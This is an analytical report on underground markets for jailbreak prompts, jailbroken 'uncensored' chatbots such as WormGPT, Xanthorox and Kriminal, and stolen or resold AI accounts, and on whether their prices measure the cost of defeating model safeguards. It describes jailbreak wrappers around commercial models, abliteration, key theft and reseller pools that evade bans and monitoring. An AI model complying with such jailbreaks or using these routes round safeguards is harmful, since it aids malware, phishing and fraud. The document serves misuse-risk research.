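# What black-market prices for jailbreaks and AI model access reveal about the cost of defeating safeguards

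## What it costs to defeat safeguards, and the argument from prices

Companies that sell access to large AI models use safeguards to stop the models from giving dangerous help, such as working malware or directions for a chemical weapon. A small trade in getting past these safeguards operates on criminal forums and messaging channels, where people sell jailbreaks (inputs or techniques that make a model give help its safeguards should block), subscriptions to chatbots that supposedly never refuse, and stolen or resold accounts with the commercial models. Paid plans for one of those chatbots cost between $12.99 and $99 a month when the security company ThreatDown examined it in August 2026. That chatbot ran on Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*.

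To estimate how much harm people will do with AI, we need a figure for what it costs an attacker to defeat a model's safeguards. Such figures are scarce, so it matters whether a seller's price list, which looks like one, measures that cost.

### Safeguards and the people who try to get past them

Safeguards come in layers. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Separate programs, usually called classifiers, screen what users type and what the model answers. Staff and software review past use for signs of abuse, and account checks and bans make it harder for a blocked user to come back. In 2026, Anthropic described a similar set of safeguards for its Claude Fable 5 model, consisting of classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

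None of these safeguards is fully reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful output just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as saying that no AI system on the market has "perfectly robust defenses". Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse on most harmful requests in a domain. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of those requests. A person with a universal jailbreak for biology can work through a long project without having to find a new way past the safeguards for each question.

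People who try to get around safeguards have different aims. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's tests, cites lone actors who used models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them in cyberattacks. Customers of the underground trade mostly want help with more ordinary crimes. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of criminal AI services, found them advertised for writing malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. Hobbyists also look for jailbreaks and post them for others to use, with no criminal intent. An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, so the price of beating a strong safeguard matters less to someone who will settle for a weaker model.

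### Discovery cost and acquisition cost

Circumvention cost is the money, time and skill an attacker needs to defeat a given safeguard for a given purpose, plus the risk of getting caught. The definition includes the purpose because a method that gets a model to write a phishing email may not get it to answer a question about pathogens.

The cost of defeating safeguards can mean either discovery cost or acquisition cost. Discovery cost is what it takes to find a working circumvention for the first time. Acquisition cost is what a particular attacker must spend to obtain one, whether by finding it, buying it or getting it free. If a specialist develops a universal jailbreak and then posts it on a public forum, the discovery cost might be two months of specialist labor. Until the developer patches the vulnerability, the acquisition cost for anyone else is a few minutes of searching.

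Anthropic's draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks makes a similar distinction. One of its four axes, "discoverability", rates how easily an attacker can obtain the technique: a public jailbreak gets the top score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero, as does one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Another axis rates the effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack once the attacker has it. The price of a prompt doesn't include this second kind of effort, because the buyer still has to make the prompt work, get usable answers out of the model and tell the good ones from the bad.

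The best-known dollar figures for breaking safeguards are discovery costs. FAR.AI put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for the weakest model it tested and at more than $14,000 for the strongest, if that model has one at all. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that these sums are "not a price anyone would pay on a market", and Timm and colleagues add that they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. A market price is direct evidence about the cost of acquisition, but analysts can only infer the cost of discovery from it.

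### Where the number enters a risk estimate

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the usual formula for misuse risk. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a success causes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, splitting the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. The attackers it considers range from amateurs to capable institutions carrying out top-priority operations.

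Circumvention cost affects the first two terms. Some would-be attackers give up when the cost is too high, and those who continue have less time and money left for the rest of the plan. The size of the effect depends on the attacker. A $500 cost might stop a bored teenager but would be negligible for a ransomware gang. The effect also varies by attacker in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of openly downloadable AI, where safeguards that sophisticated users can remove may still deter opportunistic ones, and so may still be worth having.

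*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses the cost of defeating safeguards most explicitly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In this one, an imaginary developer wants to show that an AI assistant with safeguards adds less expected harm than some threshold. The attacker is a novice "lone wolf" with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, who works for more than two weeks on causing large-scale harm.

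The risk with the assistant on the market is

R = a × D × ∫ p₁(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D the expected damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to put in, and p₁(t) the chance of success for somebody who puts in time t. The developer works out the same quantity for a world without the assistant and subtracts it. What remains is the "uplift", the harm that the assistant adds.

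Safeguards come in through p₁. Let p₀(t) be the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards, Q the number of harmful requests an attacker would put to that assistant per day, and E(r) the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

Safeguards delay an attacker's progress but don't otherwise change it. In an invented example, an attacker has 200 questions and asks ten a day. Without safeguards, the questions take 20 days. If evading safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches on day 60 the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 20, and anyone who would quit after a month never gets that far. If someone then sells a universal jailbreak that works at once, the 40-day delay shrinks to the time it takes to earn the money, find the seller and learn to use the jailbreak, and most of the protection is lost.

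The whole estimate depends on E(r), which the developer measures by paying a red team to break the safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests. Each member of the red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the hours spent against the requests fulfilled. A second team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban. The developer adds that time, combines the curves and extrapolates. The other inputs, such as the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience, come from surveys of experts, and tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help to estimate p₀ and Q. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

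In this scheme, the imaginary developer already buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford them, and the red team gets a budget to do the same. A simulation in the paper shows why. In it, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and the assistant behaves from then on as if it had no safeguards. With the example parameters, risk crosses the threshold three months later. The developer has a month to react, so it acts in time, though a faster route to harm would leave less time to spare.

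However, the model measures the attacker's effort in time, while sellers quote prices in dollars. To use a price of $100, the developer has to convert it to hours by estimating what an hour is worth to the attacker, then add the hours that no price list includes.

### Why prices look like good evidence

One weakness of red-team results is that the developer arranges the test and would like the model to pass. Employees may not want to delay a launch, people with shares in the company have a reason to fail at breaking its product, and contractors get bored. Clymer and colleagues propose paying bonuses for success, barring red-team members from holding equity, and removing weak performers. Even a motivated red team cannot do everything a criminal can, so their scheme relies on expert judgment for illegal ways around account bans.

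Traders do not have these problems, because they trade with their own money, were not chosen by the AI company, and use the illegal routes for a living. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes how underground markets now target credentials for AI models. The price of a stolen account appears to measure directly the cost of replacing a banned one, which is close to the quantity that the safety case has to ask experts for.

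Expert judgment is an unreliable substitute. In one exercise by Murray and colleagues, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how much AI would change each term of a risk model. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but the quantities are still very uncertain. Prices are also easy to collect, and they exist for models whose developers publish little about their safeguards.

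### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument, the inference starts from an asking price, the price in an advertisement as distinct from what a buyer paid. It ends with a claim that a certain kind of attacker can defeat a certain safeguard for about that sum. To get from one to the other an analyst needs five premises:

1. The good sold is the defeat of the safeguard in question.
2. Its price tracks the cost of defeating that safeguard.
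3. The buyer gets what the seller describes.
4. The offers that researchers see represent the offers that sellers make.
5. The attacker in the risk model faces the same price.

Each can fail, and each already looks doubtful in some cases. An "unrestricted" chatbot may involve no broken safeguard. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a service whose seller pitched it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers at the security company Sophos judged, with low confidence, that it ran on Qwen, an Alibaba model that anyone can download. If they are right, the subscription pays for hosting and convenience, and its price is not evidence about the safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude. Advertising can also mislead in the other direction. The seller of the Grok-based service in the opening example insisted that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone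 else's API".

The Sophos case is also a problem for the second premise. The forum advertisement listed plans at $35 to $75 a month, while the service's own website listed plans at $22 to about $47. The product cost the same to build in either case, so that cost cannot explain the difference. Without this premise, an analyst can still conclude that an attacker need not spend much more than the asking price, however much the discovery cost, if the product is real, is delivered and is available to that attacker. But the price would no longer show whether the safeguard was weak or strong.

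Lin and colleagues paid three services in 2023 and never received access. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes a supposed hacking AI that turned out to be an ordinary open model instructed to act without restrictions. It mostly retold public articles on cybersecurity.

The fourth premise is harder to check because the evidence against it is naturally hidden. Lin and colleagues gathered 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums and found 25 that offered malicious AI services. One vendor was alarmed by their questions and refused to sell. A seller with something valuable has good reason to be at least that careful, and may never advertise to strangers.

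That vendor's caution is also relevant to the fifth premise. A novice with no reputation on a forum may meet the same refusal, or pay several swindlers before finding an honest seller, and so face a higher cost than the advertised price. A state agency with its own specialists may not need the market. The asking price is the same for both but may not match the true cost to either.

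## Jailbreak prompts and unrestricted chatbots for sale

Sellers call almost everything "uncensored", whatever the buyer gets. An advertisement's wording is therefore weak evidence for the first premise, that buyers are paying for the defeat of the safeguard in question. To test that premise, an analyst has to know which model answers the buyer's requests and who holds the account with the company that runs it.

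### What the goods do

The simplest product is a jailbreak prompt, which the buyer pays for once and pastes into a commercial chatbot. If it works, it defeats the model's trained refusals, and sometimes its filters, until the developer makes a change that blocks it. The company can still monitor use and ban accounts, so buyers may lose their own accounts if the company notices.

When a seller offers subscriptions to a jailbroken commercial model, the seller holds the account with the model's developer. The customer types into the seller's website or messaging bot, which adds a jailbreak to the request and passes it to the model. This gets past refusals and filters much as a purchased prompt would. The customer also avoids the developer's account checks, and the seller bears the risk of a ban.

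Other subscriptions run on an openly downloadable model with its refusals removed. No AI company runs the model, so there are no company filters, monitoring or accounts to get around. The trained refusals were the only safeguard, and often someone other than the seller removed them and put the modified model online for free.

Some sellers also offer a private build, a model set up for a single customer. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks, puts the price of a private WormGPT at around €5,000. WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot of 2023, ran on GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021 without training it to refuse anything. The €5,000 price therefore doesn't include any cost of defeating safeguards.

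### Prices in 2023

Lin and colleagues recorded what 14 services charged in 2023 and tested nine of them. The last column below is the share of requests for malicious code that produced code a computer could compile, or turn into a program. This figure does not measure whether the program would do any damage.

| Service | Asking price | Model behind it | Code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | none supplied (jailbreak prompts) | 29% |
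| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | none supplied (jailbreak prompts) | 11% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 (inferred) | 65% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | open Llama 2 variant (inferred) | 21% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% |
| DarkBARD | $80 a month | not identified | not tested |
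| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 5% |
| DarkBERT | $90 a month | not identified | not tested |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | not identified | not tested |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | not identified | not tested |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | not identified | not tested |

Lin and colleagues identified the models by reading the source code when they had it and watching the network traffic otherwise. For the three services marked "inferred", they also trained a program to recognize a model from its answers. The program's precision and recall were both 87% in tests on known models, and its results for these three services agreed with the other clues.

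Price was a poor guide to quality in the two services that charged by the message. DarkGPT cost about 1.6 cents a message and FreedomGPT cost 10 cents. Both sellers promised uncensored answers, but DarkGPT wrote compilable code three times as often. Neither seller seems to have broken a safeguard to build its product. DarkGPT used Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored, and FreedomGPT used a version of Meta's Llama 2 from which someone else had already removed the refusals. The price difference therefore came entirely from factors other than circumvention.

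Lin and colleagues also observe that services built on jailbreak prompts were often cheaper than those built on fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose. If that held generally, it might mean that a jailbreak costs less to produce than a fine-tuned model. Their examples of cheap services are CodeGPT and MakerGPT, at ten forum tokens each. Ten tokens were apparently worth $5, the bottom of the price range they give.

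Their table only partly supports this. XXXGPT also relied on jailbreak prompts, and it cost $90 a month. EscapeGPT, which seems to have used a jailbreak on GPT-3.5, cost about $65, and BadGPT, which used the same model, cost $120. Evil-GPT needed no jailbreak and sold for a single payment of $10. Prices were mostly low for goods sold once or by the message and high for monthly subscriptions. A prompt priced at ten tokens and a $90 subscription can use the same technique, but the subscriber also pays for somebody to run the service.

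BadGPT's price is also weak evidence of what it costs to defeat safeguards. Lin and colleagues list the service as running on a censored model, and they recovered no jailbreak from it. It failed on 80% of requests for a phishing site. A customer paying $120 a month may have been renting GPT-3.5 with most of its safeguards still working. Lin and colleagues also found no clear link between a service's price and its performance.

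Three of the services, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, stopped working because OpenAI retired its Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 models on January 4, 2024, not because of safeguards. CodeGPT, MakerGPT and XXXGPT, which all relied on jailbreak prompts, were still available in March 2024.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

The premise fits the recent market better, because more of the well-known services do jailbreak a commercial model. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a survey by Ciancaglini and Sancho that the security company Trend Micro published in January 2026, found that most criminal chatbots worked this way. It found no home-built models running on criminals' own infrastructure. By exploiting someone else's model, criminals avoid paying for the computing power, data and expertise needed to train a competitive one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published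 in February 2026, also describes services that claim to have their own model but send requests to a commercial one.

Simonovich examined two chatbots that sellers had advertised on a criminal forum under the WormGPT name, and got both to reveal their hidden instructions. One, from February 2025, ran on xAI's Grok, and the other, from October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an openly downloadable model from the French company Mistral AI. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* explains that xAI can look for such instructions in its traffic and cut off the accounts that send them, but Mistral cannot do this when Mixtral runs on somebody else's computer. Only the Grok-based chatbot therefore had to survive monitoring by the model's developer.

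Coverage of these two chatbots is inconsistent about which version of WormGPT the quoted prices apply to. Simonovich gives €60 to €100 a month, or €550 a year, as the price of the original WormGPT of 2023, and Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) repeats this. The Record gives the same range for later versions. Someone who read only The Record could mistake the price of a chatbot that had no safeguards for the price of defeating Grok's.

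Xanthorox, which its seller began to advertise openly in February 2025, is much more expensive, at $300 a month. A $2,500 annual package, about $208 a month, adds customization and direct contact with the developer. The seller says that Xanthorox runs on its own model and servers. For *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo asked the chatbot for its instructions and found a jailbreak in them, which would be odd if the seller fully controlled the model. The chatbot named Google's Gemini as its underlying model, and Google confirmed to them that Xanthorox had been using its models against the rules. That confirmation makes the finding firmer than most of its kind, which rely on a chatbot's description of itself. Google also found that Xanthorox relied on other commercial products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious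 Campaigns, Google Finds*.

Kriminal, the Grok-based chatbot that ThreatDown examined in August 2026, has a more detailed price list. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* gives the monthly message allowance for each paid plan, which is enough to calculate a price per message.

| Plan | Price per month | Messages (approximate) | Cents per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | limited | 0 |
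| Agent | $12.99 | 200 | 6.5 |
| Operative | $34.99 | 600 | 5.8 |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | 1,200 | 5.0 |
| Ghost | $99.00 | 1,800 | 5.5 |

Buyers can also pay by the message, at 10 cents for Grok and 15 cents for what Kriminal presents as Anthropic's Claude. The extra 5 cents may not reflect the cost of beating stronger safeguards, because AI companies charge different rates for their models anyway and ThreatDown could not tell how Kriminal obtained its access to Claude. The website's code and the chatbot's own answers both suggest that Kriminal uses Grok, but SecureWorld notes that only the code suggests it uses Claude.

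Other services fall within or near the same range. *Hacking as a Prompt*, an article on research by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, reports that the chatbot WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month, while another, KawaiiGPT, is free. GhostGPT costs about $50 a week, according to ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime*. Professional systems at the top of the market can cost thousands of dollars, but *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, by the security company Rapid7, attributes their value to the technical setup, including the operator's reliability and connections to other criminal tools. Rapid7 calls all such prices "indicative, not definitive", because fraud, takedowns and rebranding keep changing them.

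Even when a seller has clearly jailbroken a commercial model, the price may not reflect the difficulty of defeating any one model's safeguards, because the seller may use several models. Kriminal sends some of its work to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, and Xanthorox's operator may switch between suppliers. If one developer strengthens its safeguards, an operator can move to a model that is easier to jailbreak and leave the price unchanged. At best, the price is evidence of how hard it is to jailbreak the least protected model that customers will accept.

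Lin and colleagues tested these chatbots on malicious code and phishing, as did Simonovich, while Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox mainly for malicious code and for information that criminals would want. The results are evidence about the safeguards on requests of that kind, but not about the safeguards on biological weapons questions, which developers may screen with separate and stricter filters.

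### What a subscription pays for

A subscription price has to cover model access, hosting, the interface, any anonymity the seller offers, the seller's margin, and circumvention. No seller publishes the breakdown, but a calculation with invented costs gives a rough idea of the proportions for Kriminal's cheapest paid plan, which offers 200 messages for $12.99. If the operator pays 2 cents a message for model access, a customer who uses all 200 messages costs $4. If hosting, web search and payment fees add another $3, about $6 remains for the interface, anonymity, margin and circumvention together. With any plausible figures, circumvention accounts for only part of the remainder.

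Kriminal's price list gives some reason to think that the jailbreak accounts for only a small share of the price. ThreatDown found that the jailbreak is a single block of instructions that the service adds to every request. Customers on the free plan presumably get the same block as those who pay $99, so the higher price doesn't buy a better jailbreak. A straight line fitted to the four paid plans gives a fixed charge of about $1.90 a month plus 5 cents a message, so Kriminal seems to charge mainly for use, as an ordinary software company might.

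This is weak evidence on its own, because the more expensive plans also add features, such as image generation and extra personas, and the operator could be recovering the cost of the jailbreak through the per-message charge. Better evidence comes from what people can get for free.

Lin and colleagues found a large free supply of unrestricted chatbots as early as 2023. On two public platforms for sharing chatbots, they identified 198 that would produce malicious content, and recovered 179 jailbreak prompts from them. On the one platform that published usage figures, these chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular harmless ones. EscapeGPT cost $65 a month, but its instructions resembled a jailbreak posted on a public website.

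The researchers then compared the malicious code that paid services wrote with code they got from GPT-3.5 using public jailbreaks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the closest matches for MakerGPT and XXXGPT both scored 0.84. Those maximum scores overstate the similarity, because the researchers had 3,908 answers from public jailbreaks to search for a match and only 146 from the paid services. Average similarity was low, at roughly 0.2 to 0.26. Still, each service's code was on average closer to the public-jailbreak code than to the other paid services' code, so customers probably got nothing special for their money.

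Finding a free prompt that works takes some effort. Lin and colleagues collected 744 public jailbreaks, and only 96 could still get malicious code out of GPT-3.5 when tested. Someone picking at random would have needed about eight attempts on average to find one that worked. A seller who sorts the prompts and replaces those that fail saves the customer this work. That is worth something, especially to a person with little technical skill, but its value is closer to the price of a few hours' work than to the cost of discovering a new jailbreak.

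Sellers act as though their prompts are easy to copy. Simonovich extracted the instructions from the Grok-based WormGPT, which told Grok to ignore its rules. Within a few days, the seller had changed the instructions and added orders not to reveal them.

Free software now also competes with paid chatbot subscriptions. KawaiiGPT does much the same job as the paid chatbots and relies on commercial models including Gemini and DeepSeek, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho. ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that their publishers labeled as not refusing requests, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown did not test whether the labels were accurate.

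In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for uncensored models by tracing which models and training data each one came from. They identified 11,598 and tested a random sample of 84, all of which were uncensored. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had no moderation to remove, so not every entry represents a defeated safeguard. For models that do refuse, a technique called abliteration finds and deletes the internal pattern that produces refusals, without further training. Shared scripts automate much of this process, and experienced users on criminal forums teach newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT.

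Some people pay to use these free models. One role-play chatbot in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* charges $19.99 a month and reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying. Its customers are buying hosting, an interface and convenience. Kriminal's cheapest plan, which does involve a jailbreak of a commercial model, costs less.

One reason to pay $300 a month for Xanthorox is the quality of its answers. Sancho and colleagues judged that models people run on their own hardware could not yet match those of the major providers, so a criminal who wants the best answers still needs a commercial model. They also suggested that whether the fee is worthwhile depends on how much the buyer values privacy. However, if requests go to Gemini, Google receives them, whatever the seller promises. A free model on the buyer's own computer is more private because the requests never leave it.

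Buyers may not know this, and the price can include a large premium for anonymity they don't get. The $287 difference between Xanthorox and Kriminal's cheapest plan is hard to explain by the difficulty of getting past safeguards, since both rely on jailbreak instructions given to a commercial model. Xanthorox also seems to have been trained further to strengthen its jailbreak, which would add to the seller's costs. But most of the difference could equally come from branding, the promise of privacy, or a seller testing what customers will pay.

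Even with free jailbreak prompts, the operator of a service built on a commercial model has to keep its accounts open while sending requests that the provider forbids. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) points out that Grok's terms ban both jailbreaking and reselling its output. xAI could therefore close Kriminal's accounts on either ground. This risk already seems to limit what sellers offer. Xanthorox's operator threatens to expel customers who make phishing sites, and the service's web access never worked when Sancho and colleagues tried it. They suggest that the operator held back such features to avoid Google's attention.

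A jailbreak prompt costs nothing to copy, but someone selling chatbot subscriptions has to replace every banned account. This is a continuing cost of defeating the safeguards, and the subscription price has to cover it. Its size depends on the prices of accounts and access keys, which criminals trade separately.

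## Stolen and resold access to AI models

An operator who keeps losing accounts to bans can buy new ones from thieves and resellers. Many other people buy from them too, including programmers who want cheap help with code and people in countries where the AI companies don't sell. These traders sometimes charge 70% to 90% less than the standard subscription price, according to *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an article for the identity-security company Okta.

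These traders mostly sell access to accounts that somebody else pays for, which gets the buyer past some safeguards but leaves others in place. Such discounts therefore don't show that safeguards in general are cheap to defeat. A price is evidence of what it costs to defeat a particular safeguard only if the seller is offering a way past that safeguard.

### How a stolen key becomes a subscription

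LLMjacking means using or reselling someone else's paid access to an AI model through stolen keys or accounts. The first documented cases date from mid-2024, according to the cloud security company Sysdig. A program accesses a commercial model with an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who has the key can spend the owner's money, and David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, compares it to a credit card number. Chatbots used in a browser have something similar, a session token, which keeps the user logged in without retyping the password.

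Thieves find keys that programmers have left in public code, trick employees into handing them over, or collect them with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. Okta searched one batch of infostealer data from 5,871 machines in 162 countries and found 561 login tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 of them unexpired, and 24 working API keys for four other AI services. Criminals had released the batch as a free sample to attract subscribers. An unexpired token may still fail, for example if the owner's company blocks logins from unfamiliar addresses, but a criminal with the right software could have tried all of them without paying.

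Often, one group steals access and another sells it to users. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that Google has begun to see this division of labor. Techzine describes one campaign as a coordinated supply chain for finding, checking and selling access. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions from that campaign between December 2025 and January 2026. Some intruders use the victim's computing power themselves instead of reselling access, including the China-linked hackers described in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026).

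A reseller pools the stolen keys behind one website and gives each customer a single login or key. The reseller's software forwards each request through whichever stolen key is working and tracks the customer's usage. In cases Unit 42 handled, thieves added exposed credentials to such a pool within minutes, and the owners' bills reached nearly a million dollars before anyone intervened.

### Jet Night

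The best-documented reseller is Jet Night, which appears in the November 2026 report on LLMjacking by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Jet Night advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, says a legitimate equivalent usually costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night runs on stolen keys.

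In one investigation, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and a victim was left with almost $1 million in charges that came through Jet Night. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, and Duggan treat both figures as part of the same episode, which would mean about $2 a request. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports them separately, so the charges may have built up over more than eight hours.

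Either way, a $60 monthly subscription could not have paid for this use. Jet Night would have needed roughly 16,000 subscriptions to cover that one bill at official rates. If each request really cost $2, 30 requests would have used up a subscriber's $60.

Mandiant's cases came from finance, retail, technology and transportation companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. In several, the victim had never switched on the AI service, so the intruders did. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day. These losses are not typical. Duggan points out that Google chose which cases to describe and published neither the number of incidents nor a total.

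### What a discount measures

Jet Night's black-market price does not show how hard it is to defeat safeguards, because the reseller has moved the largest expense, the cost of running the model, onto somebody else. Subtracting the official price from the black-market price therefore puts the charge for getting past safeguards at between minus $40 and minus $190 a month.

The steepest discount on record has the same explanation. In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times about underground markets that sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude plans cost up to $200 a month, according to *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese account of the interview by 龙. At 97% off, a $200 plan would cost $6.

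The discount on a stolen account has little to do with the model's safeguards. If a thief sells every stolen account for $6, the discount is 70% on a $20 plan and 97% on a $200 plan. Even if the accounts are equally easy to steal and the model refuses the same requests on both, the discounts differ because the official prices do. If the developer doubled its prices and the thief still charged $6, the discounts would grow, but the model would be no easier to misuse.

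Resellers discount models just as steeply when there are hardly any safeguards to defeat. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a reseller offering GLM, a Chinese model, at $0.053 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), 95% below the official rate of $1.12. People can already download GLM and use it without account checks or monitoring, so the discount doesn't show that its safeguards are weak. A similar discount on Claude doesn't show that Claude's safeguards are weak either.

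Discounts reflect the supply of accounts that the seller got for little or nothing, compared with the number of people who want them. The average marketplace price of accounts for Gemini, Claude and some AI coding tools more than doubled during 2026, according to Google research that SecurityBrief covered, and underground demand rose sharply over the same period. Google attributes the increase to more criminals wanting premium models and computing power. That demand could raise prices without any change in safeguards, so the increase doesn't show that safeguards became twice as hard to defeat. Faster bans could also have contributed, since users who lose accounts sooner need to buy more of them.

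The price of a stolen account can also reflect the data stored in it. According to Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire, some buyers of AI accounts want the tools and others are interested in data. A blackmailer might pay a good deal for a corporate account with a year of confidential conversations, even without ever using the model.

### Free credits and resale into China

Some resellers get cheap access by abusing free trials rather than by theft. Cloud companies give new customers free credit, and these resellers open large numbers of fake accounts to collect it. Kirk describes one that gathered $100 credits from Amazon Web Services, which offers Anthropic's models among others, and used them to answer its own customers' requests. A configuration error exposed nearly 900 active users. Resellers can gain more from start-up programs, which offer credits of up to $100,000 from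 Anthropic and $350,000 from Google.

The prices charged by the reseller with the $100 credits give a rough upper limit on the cost of beating Amazon's sign-up checks. The reseller told customers that it charged 5% to 15% of the official rate, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, so a fully used credit would bring in $5 to $15. If the business makes a profit, opening a fake account must cost less than that on average, including the email address, the payment details and the labor. This estimate relies on the reseller's own description of its business, and it would be wrong if the operator also had other income, such as from selling customers' prompts to companies that train models on them.

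Anthropic now asks some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. This should make fake Anthropic accounts more expensive, but it may do little to stop resellers who use Amazon accounts, or thieves who steal accounts after their owners have passed the check.

Many customers of these services are in China, where people cannot directly use the leading American models because China blocks them or their developers refuse to sell there. Chinese-language offers are more numerous and larger in scale than English-language ones. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman 2026, Lawfare) describes an office in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan through ordinary payment apps and forward each request through an account registered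 abroad.

This trade defeats a safeguard, the developer's regional block, yet customers often pay less than the official price. Unit 42 reproduces a Chinese advertisement for Gemini 3.1 Pro at ¥32.9, or roughly $5. Unit 42 observes that resellers cannot profit by buying tokens at full price and selling them at a discount, which is why many operators turn to stolen credentials. Because those credentials save them money, the resale price does not show how much they spend on getting around the block.

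The regional block was also the main obstacle for most of the customers. Many are developers who want cheap access and don't need a model to break its rules. An attacker in Ohio faces no regional block, so a Beijing reseller's price doesn't show what that attacker would have to spend.

### Which safeguards bought access defeats

The table shows what changes when somebody buys a stolen account or uses a reseller, assuming the seller provides the advertised model. Unit 42 warns that some resellers send requests to inferior models.

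| Safeguard | Effect of buying access |
|---|---|
| Payment records | The official bill goes to a victim or uses up a promotional credit, so it does not lead to the buyer |
| Identity checks | The account is in somebody else's name, or an invented one |
| Regional blocks | Requests reach the developer through an account in a permitted country |
| Bans | The buyer or reseller moves to another account |
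| Monitoring | The developer can still see the requests but has trouble telling who sent them |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Usually none |
| Trained refusals | None |

Attackers have good reasons to want the first four. Besides bans, they have to worry about payments, which leave a trail for investigators, according to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*. Resale can also partly defeat monitoring. A reseller may mix one attacker's requests with those of hundreds of harmless customers and spread them over dozens of accounts, which leaves less evidence for software that looks for suspicious patterns within a single account.

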